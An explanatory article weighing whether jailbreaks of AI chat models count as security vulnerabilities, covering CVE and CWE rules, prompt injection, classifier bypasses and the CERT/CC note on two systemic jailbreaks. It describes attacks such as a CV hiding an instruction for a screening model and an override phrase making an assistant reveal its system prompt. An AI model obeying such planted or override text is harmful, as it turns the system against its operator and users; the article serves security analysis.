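# Should Jailbreaks Be Treated as Security Vulnerabilities?

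## What is a jailbreak, and what does security mean by a vulnerability?

A jailbreak is an input technique by which a user gets an artificial intelligence (AI) model to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent. The word comes from mobile phones, where it means removing the manufacturer's restrictions from one's own device. In computer security, a vulnerability is a weakness in a system that an attacker can exploit to violate the system's security policy. Since the 1990s, security specialists have developed shared practices for handling vulnerabilities, including public catalogue numbers, severity scores, patches and conventions about who is told of a problem first. People disagree about how many of these practices suit jailbreaks, partly because "jailbreak" and "vulnerability" each have several meanings.

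### How a chat model comes to refuse

A developer first trains a chat model on a very large body of text to estimate which token (a word or piece of a word) is likely to come next in any passage. At that stage, if the training text contained the information for a recipe, a suitable opening tends to elicit it, whether the recipe is for bread or a nerve agent.

Refusal comes from further training. The developer gathers harmful requests, gives the model examples of declining them, has people or other models rate its answers, and adjusts its parameters to make highly rated answers more likely. A common version of this is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. The training produces a tendency to refuse that is spread across the same billions of numbers that hold everything else the model has learned, so an engineer cannot find a line of code that blocks requests about nerve agents.

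Because that tendency sometimes fails, developers add safeguards around the model. The research nonprofit FAR.AI, in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), lists input and output filters, and monitors that read a model's reasoning before it answers. Many of these filters are classifiers, smaller AI systems that check inputs or outputs and block those they classify as dangerous. A harmful request may therefore have to get past an input classifier, the model's own training, and an output classifier. Developers can also limit who has access to the model.

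Researchers were already calling failures of these measures vulnerabilities in the first year after ChatGPT's release. In *Use of LLMs for Illicit Purposes*, Mozes, He and colleagues (2023) sorted the literature into threats (such as a model writing phishing emails or malware), prevention measures, and vulnerabilities (the gaps left by imperfect prevention). They classed jailbreaking as a vulnerability because it brings back a threat that the developer thought it had dealt with. The field was very young, and only three of the fifteen papers they discussed under vulnerabilities had been peer reviewed.

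### Narrow and universal jailbreaks

Jailbreaks vary widely in how many requests and models they work on. A narrow jailbreak unblocks one or a few specific behaviours. A universal jailbreak is a single technique that unblocks a wide range of harmful requests on a model, so an attacker doesn't have to devise a new technique for each request. A jailbreak transfers if it also works on models other than the one it was developed on.

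The threshold for calling a jailbreak universal is a matter of convention. FAR.AI counts a jailbreak as universal if it succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks. Its researchers built a toolkit that recombines known attack components, ran several hundred thousand prompts against four leading models, and estimated how much an attacker with the same toolkit would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak. For Grok 4.5, $58 was enough to develop an attack that worked in every domain they tested, and $24 was enough for the cyber domain alone. They found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol or for Claude Fable 5, the Anthropic model that a government had intervened over the month before because of a reported jailbreak. They estimated that finding one this way would probably cost more than $14,000.

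These sums measure how hard the search is with one particular toolkit, and FAR.AI warns that a good result does not certify a model as secure. The threshold also excludes narrow jailbreaks. An attack that works on a tenth of the requests in a domain falls well short of it, even though that tenth might include the one request an attacker cares about.

### Who attacks whom

People often confuse jailbreaks with prompt injection. Simon Willison (2024), the software developer who named prompt injection, complained about this in a post titled *Prompt injection and jailbreaking are not the same thing*. By his definitions, as reproduced in maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*, a jailbreak tries to subvert the safety filters built into a model. A prompt injection targets an application built on top of a model, and it works because the application combines its developer's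 trusted instructions with someone else's untrusted text in a single prompt.

*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), gives a hypothetical example of the second kind. A recruiter has a model score job applications, and one candidate hides a line of text in a CV telling the model to approve it for interview. The model receives the recruiter's instructions and the CV as a single sequence of tokens, with no enforced boundary between them, so it may follow the hidden instruction. The candidate is the attacker and the recruiter is the victim, even though the candidate never had direct access to the system.

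In a jailbreak, the attacker is the user. *Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework* (2026) describes this user as logged in and authorised to give the system commands, but asking for something the system may not do in any context. *Beware EviLLM* (2026) observes that in many jailbreaks it is unclear who the victim is. For example, when a user gets a model to write a convincing phishing message, the user has what they wanted and has broken the developer's rules, while the person who may lose money has never used the model.

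Jailbreaks and prompt injections overlap, and some attacks are both. Many writers also speak of "direct" prompt injection, in which the user's own text overrides the application developer's instructions, and reserve "indirect" for cases like the CV. Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of injection techniques, point out that a jailbreak is defined by the attacker's goal and target, and a prompt injection by how the attack works. A customer who makes a shop's support bot recommend a competitor has carried out an injection but not a jailbreak, because the attack doesn't involve the model's safety training. A harmful request to a model with no application around it can be a jailbreak, but it isn't an injection because there is nothing to inject into. The difference is clearest with indirect injection, where a third party plants instructions in content that the model reads and so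 turns the model against its own user or operator. The term "prompt injection" without an adjective is best kept for this indirect kind.

### What counts as a vulnerability

Security has no single official definition of *vulnerability* either. The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) lists more than a dozen from government publications. The loosest is "the inability to withstand adversity". Most of the others describe a weakness that someone could exploit or trigger, and several add that doing so violates the system's security policy.

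The CVE Program, a voluntary international body, maintains the public catalogue of Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures. Its definition of a vulnerability has the most practical weight because it governs which problems receive a catalogue number. The program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), in force since 25 August, define a vulnerability in two parts. The first is an instance of one or more weaknesses in a product that someone can exploit, with a negative impact on confidentiality, integrity or availability. The second is a set of conditions or behaviours that allows the "violation of an explicit or implicit security policy". A semicolon joins the two parts, without "and" or "or". The second part matches word for word the definition in *Vulnerability*, a page from CERT/CC, a long-standing centre for coordinating vulnerability reports. The page lists design decisions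 and unexpected interactions between systems as possible causes, alongside software defects.

Security traditionally protects the confidentiality, integrity and availability of a system. The system loses confidentiality when someone reads what they should not, integrity when someone alters what they should not, and availability when the people entitled to use it cannot.

A security policy is sometimes a document, but more often nobody has written it down. MITRE, which runs the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), defines it in the *CWE Glossary* as the set of valid behaviours, properties and resources for a product in operation, and adds that it is generally implicit in the code or in the programmer's assumptions. For example, a bank doesn't need to state that one customer may not read another's statements. The policy also determines who counts as an attacker, which MITRE defines as anyone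 who tries to reach behaviours or resources outside what the product is meant to allow that person.

The CWE catalogues classes of weakness, which are recurring types of mistake, and the CVE list records individual cases. SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command, is a class, numbered CWE-89. OpenSSF's *Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE)* explains that a specific instance in a specific product gets a CVE number once it is public. An exploit is the technique or code that takes advantage of such an instance, and a patch is a change that removes the instance from the product. The US National Vulnerability Database's *Vulnerabilities* page still shows an older CVE definition, under which the remedy is typically a change to the code but can also be a change to a specification or the complete removal of a feature.

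### One bug from report to advisory

A hypothetical file-sharing server lets guests download files from one public folder without logging in. A researcher discovers that a guest who puts the symbols for "go up one folder" into a file name can fetch any file on the machine. This is a common class of weakness called path traversal (CWE-22). It violates an implicit policy that guests stay in the public folder, and it causes a loss of confidentiality.

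The researcher reports the fault only to the company's security address, with enough detail for its engineers to reproduce it. Under this practice, called coordinated disclosure, the researcher tells the vendor first and publishes after a fix or an agreed delay. The engineers reproduce the fault and accept that it is a vulnerability.

The bug now needs a CVE number. The CVE Program authorises several kinds of organisation, many of them vendors, to assign these numbers as CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs). The CNA with the most appropriate remit, often the vendor itself, has the right of first refusal. If the company had denied that the bug was a vulnerability, the researcher could have formally disputed the decision. If the bug had already been public and the company had refused to assign a number or had not responded within 72 hours, the decision would have passed to a supervising body in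 the programme. The company reserves one number because the bug has one independent fix. A second product containing the same faulty code would share that number.

The bug then gets a severity score from 0 to 10 under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), based on how easily an attacker can use it and how much damage follows. A flaw that lets anyone on the internet read every file without a password, but change nothing, scores 7.5 under version 3.1. The vendor often supplies the score, and the NVD adds its own to some entries.

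Both sides keep the flaw secret while the engineers work, a period called the embargo. The patch is short. Before opening a file, the server now works out where the name really leads and refuses anything outside the public folder. If the engineers miss a variant, the CVE rules allow a second number for the remaining hole.

On release day the company publishes an advisory with the CVE number, the affected versions and the version that contains the fix. A vendor that assigns its own numbers must put this information where anyone can read it without registering. The matching CVE record should appear within 24 hours of the number becoming public and must appear within 72. It must identify an affected product and the type or cause of the vulnerability, although an authority that cannot yet determine the type may say so. Administrators can then search their systems for the number and install the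 new version. Those who delay are more exposed than before, because attackers can read the advisory too.

### What depends on the label

Everything after the researcher's first message depended on the company agreeing that the bug was a vulnerability. Under the CVE rules, other authorities that assign CVE numbers should accept a supplier's finding that a vulnerability exists. If an authority cannot reach a clear decision after a good-faith effort, it should lean towards assigning a number. It may not base its decision solely on the type of technology, and the rules give artificial intelligence as an example.

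Calling a problem a vulnerability affects who must be told about it. An authority considering whether to assign a number to a vulnerability in another company's product should make a reasonable effort to notify that company. If a vendor that assigns its own numbers finds a fault in a component from another supplier that also assigns its own, it must report the fault to that supplier. The rules also recommend publication when people other than the vendor need to act or assess their risk. None of these rules apply to an ordinary complaint about a product's behaviour. It goes to customer support, and the vendor may never mention it to anyone.

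The CVE rules set deadlines for publishing vulnerability records but not for repairing products, and an authority should assign a CVE number whether or not a fix exists. Pressure to repair products quickly comes from the disclosure policies of vendors and reporters. A common convention is to give the vendor ninety days, after which many reporters publish even if the vendor has done nothing.

Labeling a problem a vulnerability also puts it on a common severity scale, CVSS. Customers with hundreds of pending updates use CVSS scores to decide what to install first, and they can compare scores from different vendors. Vendors can grade problems outside this system however they choose, or not at all.

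Whether a jailbreak counts as a vulnerability can affect the legal risk to the person who reports it. Many vendors' disclosure policies contain a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against researchers who look for vulnerabilities in good faith and follow the policy's reporting rules. The promise usually covers only what the policy lists as in scope. Someone who tests a chat model by getting it to produce forbidden content has probably broken the developer's terms of use. If the policy doesn't list jailbreaks, that person may risk losing their account and have no promise of protection from legal action.

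## Does a jailbreak meet the definition of a vulnerability?

Strictly speaking, a jailbreak is a way of exploiting a vulnerability. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, a July 2026 newsletter article, describes jailbreaks to security practitioners as the AI equivalent of vulnerability exploitation. The vulnerability, if there is one, is the gap in the safeguards that lets the technique work, and several techniques may exploit the same gap. A 2025 post on ICLR Blogposts, a site attached to a machine learning conference, urges researchers to distinguish new vulnerabilities from better attacks on old ones. Most people use "jailbreak" for both the technique and the gap, so the dispute is about whether the gap counts as a vulnerability.

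### The argument that it does

People who call jailbreaks vulnerabilities rely on four premises: there is an adversary, the developer has stated a policy, the adversary can repeatedly bypass it, and this causes harm.

The adversary is the easiest part of the definition to establish, because a user who jailbreaks a model is deliberately trying to get what the safeguards block. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) assigns unintended failures to safety and deliberate attacks to security, which would put jailbreaks under security. But it also acknowledges that misuse is hard to place in either category.

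A stated policy often exists too. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) treats jailbreaks as attempts to evade a safety policy, and grades each response as violating or not violating a written standard. Testers send a harmful request, then a version altered by an attack technique, and compare the results. If a model answers the plain request, it has failed a safety test, but nobody has jailbroken it. Damianakis and Psounis likewise want evaluators to measure resistance to harmful requests separately from resistance to jailbreaks.

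It is harder to say whether the bypass is repeatable, because chat models vary in their answers. A model might refuse a request many times and then comply. *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (Spring, Galyardt and colleagues, 2020), from the Carnegie Mellon institute that houses CERT/CC, suggests that an acceptable error rate could serve as a statistical system's security policy. An attacker would violate that policy by supplying inputs that would otherwise be rare. If this policy were applied to refusals, one lucky answer would not count as a breach, but a technique that makes a rare failure happen most of the time would. The paper concedes that security analysts find such policies difficult to reason about.

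Jailbreaks differ most in how much harm they do, but not every definition of a vulnerability requires harm. The part of the CVE definition about violating a security policy doesn't mention impact. CERT/CC also gives a looser working definition, in which a vulnerability is an undesirable, exploitable and probably unintended feature that lets an attacker do things they otherwise couldn't. A jailbreak that gets a user an answer the product would have withheld seems to fit.

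### Objections and replies

A jailbreak can still count as a vulnerability when the attacker is the product's own user, because attackers don't have to be outsiders. CVSS has a setting for the privileges an attacker needs (none, low or high), which allows for attackers with legitimate accounts. For example, a bank customer might log in to their own account and find a way to read another customer's statements.

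The more serious objection is that a jailbreak often breaches nobody's data or system, whereas that bank customer has reached someone else's data. *Data Security in Large Language Models* (2025) replies that jailbreaks undermine the integrity and trustworthiness of what these systems produce. This stretches the word "integrity", since the user asked for the output and nobody altered it without their knowledge. A better reply is that the developer lets people use the model's abilities on certain conditions, and a jailbreak gives the user an ability that the developer did not grant. This reply works only if those conditions are part of the product's *security* policy.

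Critics also say that the policy is too vague to violate. According to an account that Willison cited in June 2026, the reported jailbreak behind the government's intervention over Claude Fable 5 amounted to the request "fix this code", which many programmers would call ordinary work. An implicit policy works best when everyone would agree on what it forbids, as with the bank statements. People disagree far more about requests to find and fix faults in code, which can help both attackers and defenders. A written list makes the limits clearer. Anthropic has published examples of what Fable's cyber classifiers should block, chosen because they help attackers much more than defenders. It warns that the classifiers may change, but a tester can at least check a disputed case against the policy in force that day.

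Another objection is that the output is available elsewhere. In *Jailbreaking*, an article from a research group at KU Leuven, Van hamme argues that a successful jailbreak gives an attacker little that search engines, textbooks and online communities do not. An attacker also has easier routes, such as downloading a model from which someone has already removed the refusals. Van hamme considers this temporary because models are becoming more capable and autonomous. Even when the output is available elsewhere, that only makes the vulnerability less serious. A guest who escapes the public folder on the file server has exploited a bug, even if the stolen file is also on the company's website.

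Michael Bargury, co-founder of the security company Zenity, argues in *Assume Breach When Building AI Apps* (2024) that jailbreaks are "expected behavior", not vulnerabilities. Online communities race to jailbreak each new model and usually succeed within minutes. A public event at the DEF CON security conference reportedly collected more than 17,000 jailbreaking conversations, yet people kept finding jailbreaks at the same rate. Bargury thinks nobody could list all the quirks of human language that might jailbreak a model.

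This is a good reason to doubt that a catalogue of jailbreaks would help, but it doesn't settle whether jailbreaks are vulnerabilities. Engineers expect bugs in any large program and still call some of them vulnerabilities. Bargury himself advises withholding capabilities that an application doesn't need and monitoring it for abuse, which is how a careful engineer would treat any component with a known weakness.

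Some of the disagreement arises because people use the label for different purposes. Miessler, in *Is Prompt Injection a Vulnerability?*, describes a similar dispute over bounty hunters who report prompt injection without showing what an attacker could do with it. Companies that pay for reports reasonably want a specific attack and impact, because they are looking for acute problems to fix. An engineer designing the whole system may need to plan for the general weakness long before anyone can demonstrate a specific attack or its impact.

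### Flaw, feature or user error

The NCSC's guidance, as Mozes and colleagues summarise it, divides vulnerabilities into three kinds. A flaw is unintended functionality caused by poor design or implementation mistakes. A feature is intended functionality that an attacker can misuse. A user error is a mistake by someone using the system, such as an administrator. Mozes and colleagues class language model vulnerabilities as flaws, without arguing against the alternatives.

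A jailbreak usually involves both a flaw and a feature. The flaw is in the safeguards, because the developer meant the model to refuse and it didn't. The feature is often an ability that the developer wanted, such as following detailed instructions or playing a character, which the attacker misuses in a way that refusal training did not cover. User error is a poor fit, because the user of a jailbroken model has made no mistake. The closest equivalent is a company that accidentally switches off a filter and leaves its chatbot exposed.

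All three kinds are vulnerabilities, so a jailbreak can still be one even if it is called a feature. *What is a vulnerability?*, a 2017 answer from the European Union's aviation safety agency (EASA), also includes weaknesses that result from an intended feature, but it requires that someone could exploit the weakness to compromise the affected system's network and information security. Someone who gets a chatbot to explain how to make a poison may not have compromised either.

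The survey *Jailbreaking LLMs & VLMs* (2026) uses "feature" in another sense when it calls jailbreaking an "unavoidable output feature" of language models. The phrase means that jailbreaking follows from how the models work. A property can be unavoidable without being intended, and it can still be a weakness even if nobody knows how to remove it.

### When no line of code is wrong

Security analysts usually trace a vulnerability to a mistake in a particular piece of software. Nobody can do that for a failed refusal, since refusal comes from training. Spring and colleagues considered a similar problem before chatbots became popular. They asked whether a CERT/CC note about models trained by gradient descent deserved a CVE number. Gradient descent is the standard procedure for adjusting a neural network's numbers, and attackers can cause models trained this way to misclassify inputs at will.

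Read literally, the rules then in force made the problem with gradient descent a vulnerability, because they told numbering authorities to count any violation of a product's security policy and didn't require a faulty line of code. Yet several of the researchers and CERT/CC analysts preferred to call it a class of weakness. Nobody owns gradient descent the way a vendor owns a product, and attackers can't reach every model trained with it. Many organisations also require their staff to promptly fix anything with a CVE number, and there was no real fix to apply. The paper makes no final recommendation.

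A finished model is an easier case than an algorithm, because it is a product with an identifiable version. Spring and colleagues mention CVE-2019-8760, a vulnerability in Apple's Face ID that Apple fixed by improving its machine learning models. Apple released few details, but the entry suggests that a failure of learned behaviour can receive a CVE number. It is weaker support for giving jailbreaks CVE numbers. Face ID exists to keep other people out of a phone, so its failure is more clearly a security matter than a jailbreak is.

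The title of a much-cited 2019 paper, *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, seems to suggest the opposite. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues studied images altered too slightly for a person to notice but enough to make a classifier mislabel them. They asked whether these alterations exploit random glitches or real patterns in the data.

The researchers started with CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories. They altered each photograph until an ordinary classifier assigned it to a chosen target category, then labeled it with that category. A picture that still looked like a dog might carry the label "cat". They trained a new classifier only on these pictures and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels. It got 63.3% right when they had picked the target categories at random, and 43.7% when they had used a fixed rule that always gave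 a wrong category. Guessing would score about 10%, and training on the original data gave 95.3%. The alterations must therefore have contained patterns that people can't see but that help to identify real cats and dogs.

The finding also helps explain why attacks transfer between models. Models trained on similar data tend to learn similar patterns, so an alteration that fools one often fools another.

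Other researchers have since narrowed the claim. In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) built altered images that fooled their target 98.6% of the time. They fooled a freshly trained model only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for images made with the standard method. The new images contained no patterns that would help another classifier learn to sort ordinary photographs. In a response published with the article, Ilyas and colleagues agreed that such bugs exist, but said that fixing them would not remove the adversarial examples that exploit patterns in the data. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) found both kinds in their tests for *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*. The smallest alterations often exploited blind spots of a single model, while larger ones mostly exploited patterns in the data. Gorton and Lewis (2025) write in *Adversarial Examples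 Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* that researchers still don't agree on the underlying mechanism.

None of this makes jailbreaks intended behaviour, because Ilyas and colleagues use "feature" to mean a pattern in the data that helps to predict a label, whereas the NCSC uses it to mean something the maker meant the product to do. *Unleashing the Unseen* (2024) provides some evidence that the 2019 account extends to language models, as it found that harmless patterns in text can also act as attacks on them. But an image classifier that calls a dog a cat is wrong whatever its developer's rules are, while a jailbroken model may give an accurate answer that is a failure only because it breaks the developer's policy. The research can help to explain why such attacks exist and spread, but it can't be used to decide whether the policy they violate is a security policy.

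### Does a security policy cover what users may obtain?

On a narrow reading, a security policy protects data, accounts and machines from people not entitled to them. Spring and colleagues come close to this reading when they write that ensuring a system follows "a particular substantive policy choice" is not usually a security question, although they were discussing bias and fairness, not deliberate misuse. A rule that a chatbot must not explain how to make nerve agents is also a choice about what the system should do. If such choices fall outside security, most jailbreaks do not meet the definition of a vulnerability.

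The wording of the definitions better supports the broad reading. Under MITRE's definition, for example, a product's security policy includes its valid behaviours. If a developer has ruled out certain answers, producing them is not valid behaviour, and a user who obtains them has violated the policy.

*AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (2024) distinguishes safety, which concerns the harmful consequences of AI failures, from security, which concerns the protection of particular components, properties or functions. On this view, security can cover a model's refusal mechanism, while the harm done with the forbidden answer remains a safety matter.

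Companies set their own boundaries between jailbreaks and vulnerabilities. OpenAI's security bounty programme, for instance, takes reports of users reaching functions beyond their authorised permissions, but its public safety programme excludes jailbreaks. In both cases a user gets something the company has restricted, so the distinction depends on which restrictions the company treats as permissions.

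The broad reading, if unrestricted, would count every violation of an organization's own rules as a vulnerability. It would be sensible to count only violations of rules meant to stop an adversary from causing harm.

### Four test cases

If a customer coaxes a shop's chatbot into telling a rude joke, that isn't a vulnerability on the narrow reading, because the customer has gained no access to anything. On an unrestricted broad reading it would be a very minor one, since the shop had told the bot to be polite. The restricted broad reading gives a more useful answer. It excludes the joke because the politeness rule protects the shop's image and was never a defence against attackers. SecurityBrief reports that OpenAI's public safety programme excludes jailbreaks that only produce rude language or information that is easy to find with a search engine.

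A system prompt contains the instructions that an application's developer places before the user's message. If the developer meant to keep it secret, disclosing it is a loss of confidentiality, so it meets the definition of a vulnerability even on the narrow reading. Mozes and colleagues class the disclosure as a vulnerability because knowing the instructions can help someone get around them.

The text has to be genuine, though, and a model can invent a plausible prompt. In a case that Cullen (2025) recorded in a CERT/CC vulnerability note, the Chinese developer DeepSeek said that the supposed system prompt was a hallucination and no information had leaked. It therefore called the attack a traditional jailbreak and not an "architectural-level vulnerability". DeepSeek was applying the narrow reading, under which the same exchange would have counted as a vulnerability if the prompt had been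 real.

A jailbreak that produces weapons instructions may expose no private data and damage no computer, yet it could lead to far more harm than the theft of a system prompt. The narrow reading of the definition excludes this case. The broad reading includes it because the rule against giving such instructions exists to stop an adversary from getting them. The instructions must also be usable to cause that harm. *“Not Aligned” is Not “Malicious”* (2025) found that many apparent jailbreaks in existing evaluations were hallucinations that posed no threat. A model that invents a useless recipe has still failed to refuse, so its safeguards have a gap, but a report based only on the lack of a refusal would overstate the danger.

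A classifier bypass looks most like a conventional vulnerability. The classifier is a separate component that exists only to block certain content, and its developer can specify that content in writing. An attacker who reliably gets a forbidden request past it has defeated a security control, even on the view that security protects particular components. If the model behind the classifier still refuses, the attacker has found a weakness in one layer but not yet a way to violate the whole system's policy. If the model answers, the attacker has violated that policy too. A strict defender of the narrow reading could still say that no data or machine was compromised, but would have to explain why a control built to stop attackers is not part of the product's security.

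## How do security bodies and AI developers classify jailbreaks today?

### Model behaviour under the CVE rules

A classifier bypass looks more like a conventional vulnerability than most jailbreaks do, but the CVE rules may exclude it. The CVE Program advises numbering authorities not to count the ability to bypass "inherently imperfect" detection or exploit mitigation as a vulnerability. For example, antivirus scanners are expected to miss some malicious files, and each missed file isn't treated as a new vulnerability in the scanner. The program makes exceptions, such as when a detection or mitigation technique is fundamentally ineffective or when one implementation of it has a specific vulnerability.

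The provision doesn't mention jailbreaks, but a classifier that estimates whether a request is dangerous is also a detector that misses some cases. An authority that applied the provision to such a classifier would refuse to assign a number to a rewording that got past it, but would still assign one to a bug that let users switch it off. A universal jailbreak might or might not get a number. If one technique gets nearly every forbidden request past a classifier, a critic could call the classifier fundamentally ineffective, while its developer could reply that it still stops everyone who doesn't know the technique.

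Refusal training fits the provision less well because it shapes the model's own behaviour rather than placing a detector in front of the model. The more relevant rule for a failed refusal is the one that requires a security impact, such as more access for an attacker, less availability, or another violation of security policy. Applying that rule again raises the question of whether a rule about content is a security policy.

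The CVE Program's rules on physical attacks suggest one way to decide whether a jailbreak is a vulnerability. Authorities should not normally count physical attacks as vulnerabilities unless the product has a security feature, a supported claim or a policy that defends against them. For example, a phone that is supposed to erase itself after too many wrong passcodes is vulnerable if a thief can get around that defence. Developers say their safeguards block requests for help with weapons, so a jailbreak that defeats those safeguards would count by the same test. However, the CVE Program applies this test only to physical attacks.

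The programme has been working on more definite guidance since at least January 2025, when a working group on AI was drafting a document about when AI-related vulnerabilities should receive numbers (CVE Board, 2025). A blog post on the subject followed in February. By October the group had drafted a playbook for organisations that release products containing AI, which concentrated on prompt injection and on bugs in the software that loads model files. The group told the board that most problems arise in applications of AI models, not in the models themselves (CVE Board, 2025). Attendees also discussed the need for precise guidance on how vulnerabilities differ from weaknesses and exploits.

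The rules that took effect in August 2026 still let each authority use its judgement in hard cases. But they require the programme to consider new guidance if a consensus develops around a "vulnerability-like" issue, a term that fairly describes a jailbreak.

NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues against assigning any CVE numbers to models. It compares a model to a database. In an SQL injection attack, the database runs the query correctly, and the fault lies with the application that passed on the attacker's text. Similarly, a model that receives a jailbreak prompt applies its parameters as trained, and the application around it has failed to detect or limit the request.

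NVIDIA proposes two tests before anyone assigns a vulnerability number to a model. The first is whether the model has failed at its intended function in a way that violates a security property. The second is whether a number would help users find and fix a problem in that particular model, or would only repeat that all models are open to a known kind of attack. NVIDIA thinks the answers nearly always weigh against assigning one. Its one exception is a model that an attacker has corrupted during training, because it is a distinct file that people can track and replace.

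The second test is more persuasive. A CVE number prompts administrators to find and replace an affected version, but "language models can be jailbroken" doesn't identify a version to replace. However, a jailbreak that works on one version of a model and fails on the next could pass this test. The first test relies on a summary of the CVE definition that mentions confidentiality, integrity and availability but omits the part about violating a security policy.

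The database comparison is also limited because developers train chat models, unlike databases, to decline certain requests, so a jailbreak defeats a defence inside the model. And when one company supplies both the model and the application, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT, that company has to deal with the fault whether it is attributed to the model or the application.

When several products are vulnerable because they all use another product's functionality, the CVE rules give each vulnerable product its own number if there is a secure way to use that functionality, and one shared number if there isn't. NVIDIA's position therefore depends on there being a secure way to build on a model that can be jailbroken. If the worst outcome is stolen data, restricting what the model can access may be enough, but if it is the model's text itself, the application would need an output filter that attackers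 can't also bypass.

### Weakness classes for prompting

If jailbreaks are too general for individual CVE numbers, they might belong in the CWE, the catalogue of recurring types of weakness. In April 2026, its maintainers grouped 17 entries under the title *Weaknesses Related to AI/ML Products*. Thirteen are ordinary software weaknesses that often turn up in AI products, including the path traversal fault from the file server example. The other four are specific to AI, but none is a class for failed refusals.

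The entry people most often associate with prompting is CWE-1427, *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*. It covers products that build prompts from outside data in a way that makes the model fail to tell a user's text from the developer's instructions, and it lists prompt injection as an alternative name. According to a note in the entry, analysts might need a different one if the core concern is jailbreaking, because the root cause may be a different weakness. The same applies to prompts built from third-party sources that the product should not have trusted, as can happen in indirect prompt injection. The note doesn't name an alternative entry for either case.

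CWE-1426 comes closer to describing a jailbreak. It covers products that use a generative model without adequately checking that the output fits the intended "security, content, or privacy policy". Because that includes content, a forbidden answer can be evidence of a weakness even when no data has leaked. But the weakness is the missing or inadequate check on the output, so the entry covers little about why the model gave the answer.

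CWE-1039, which concerns automated recognition systems that misclassify altered inputs, could also cover part of the problem. Its examples are images and audio, but the description also fits a safeguard classifier that mistakes a disguised harmful request for a harmless one. The last of the four, CWE-1434, covers badly chosen settings that make a model produce too many erroneous outputs.

An analyst could therefore file the same successful jailbreak under CWE-1039 for the input classifier or CWE-1426 for the unchecked answer, but would have no obvious place to file the model's failure to refuse. CWE acknowledged in April that it was still difficult to distinguish common attacks on AI from the weaknesses that make them possible. The term "jailbreak" has this problem because it refers to what the attacker does rather than to the weakness. CWE's maintainers don't require a weakness to involve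 a faulty line of code. They define most weaknesses by insecure behaviour, which can come from data as well as from design, code or configuration.

CWE (2026) released version 5.0 on 28 October, with 16 new weaknesses and a way to record which stage of an AI system's development a piece of guidance applies to. The entry for CWE-1427 now lists training as one point where the weakness can arise, if the developer doesn't allow for malicious inputs. The entry still includes the warning about jailbreaking.

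By mid-November 2026, 29 CVE records cited CWE-1427, the category for prompting vulnerabilities. One describes a vulnerability in DeepSeek-Reasonix, an open-source tool from the developer esengine. The vulnerability affects versions up to 2.52.0, and version 2.53.0 fixes it. The record also identifies the faulty file and function, so it has everything a conventional entry needs.

Another record, published on 11 November, is closer to a jailbreak. A logged-in user of REMS, a monitoring product from OpsTree Solutions, can tell its chat assistant to ignore its rules and reveal its system prompt. The security company VulnCheck assigned the number and scored the problem 5.3 out of 10 under the newest version of CVSS, reasoning that the disclosure could help someone craft further attacks. Microsoft and Anthropic say they would not treat the disclosure of a system prompt as a vulnerability or a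 cybersecurity risk in their own services. Whether such a case enters the catalogue can therefore depend on who assigns the number.

### Catalogues of attacks

Several other widely used references classify attacks or risks and leave it to others to decide whether a product has a vulnerability. OWASP, a nonprofit that ranks software security risks, classifies jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection, the first entry in its 2025 Top 10 for LLM applications. MITRE's ATLAS, a catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems, lists jailbreaking and prompt injection separately. NIST's 2025 taxonomy of attacks on machine learning (AI 100-2) distinguishes attacks by who supplies the text. It groups jailbreaks with direct attacks and treats indirect prompt injection as a separate type.

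Microsoft (2024) classified prompt injection as a kind of jailbreak, the reverse of OWASP's approach. Its post of 4 June 2024 divided jailbreaks into "classic" jailbreaks, in which an authorised user tries to extend their own powers over the system, and indirect prompt injection.

Because of these differences, figures for one category are poor evidence about the other. A count of "prompt injection" reports under OWASP's definition would include users asking for forbidden recipes, while analysts are advised to consider putting jailbreaks somewhere other than CWE-1427, which has 29 records. Merging the categories also obscures who the victim is. A company that reads about a "jailbreak" in Microsoft's sense can't tell whether one of its own users has misbehaved or an outsider has turned its assistant against it.

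### The CERT/CC note on two jailbreaks

The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) put two jailbreaks through the process it uses for software bugs and published the result on 25 April 2025 as vulnerability note VU#667211, *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks*. David Kuzsmar reported the first jailbreak, which he called "Inception", and Jacob Liddle reported the second. Both work through conversation, and nearly identical wording succeeded on every affected service.

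The note lists eight services as affected by Inception: ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, DeepSeek, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and Mistral. The second jailbreak affected all of them except Meta AI. CERT/CC took the shared wording as a sign of a systemic weakness in many popular AI systems. It tracked the jailbreaks under its own numbers, VU#667211.1 and VU#667211.2, and listed no CVE number for either.

The note describes the jailbreaks as "low severity" on their own, but they let an attacker obtain instructions about controlled substances and weapons, or have a service write phishing emails and malware. The note adds that the risk is greater because the jailbreaks are systemic, and that an attacker can use a legitimate AI service as a proxy to hide their activity. It gives no numerical score and doesn't explain how a technique that yields weapons instructions can be of low severity. "On their own" plausibly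 refers to the bypass, before anyone uses what it produces.

CERT/CC began notifying the developers seven weeks before publication. It contacted Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI on 6 March, Meta on 18 March and X, the company then listed for Grok, on 8 April. Only DeepSeek gave a statement. The note lists the status of the other six as "unknown", so it is unclear whether they disputed the finding, fixed the problem or ignored the message. Microsoft is not in the vendor list, although the note lists its Copilot as affected.

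According to the solutions section of the published account, various vendors had provided statements and altered their services to prevent the jailbreaks, but the only statement in the vendor list is from DeepSeek, dated 27 March. The account is therefore weak evidence of how the industry as a whole responded.

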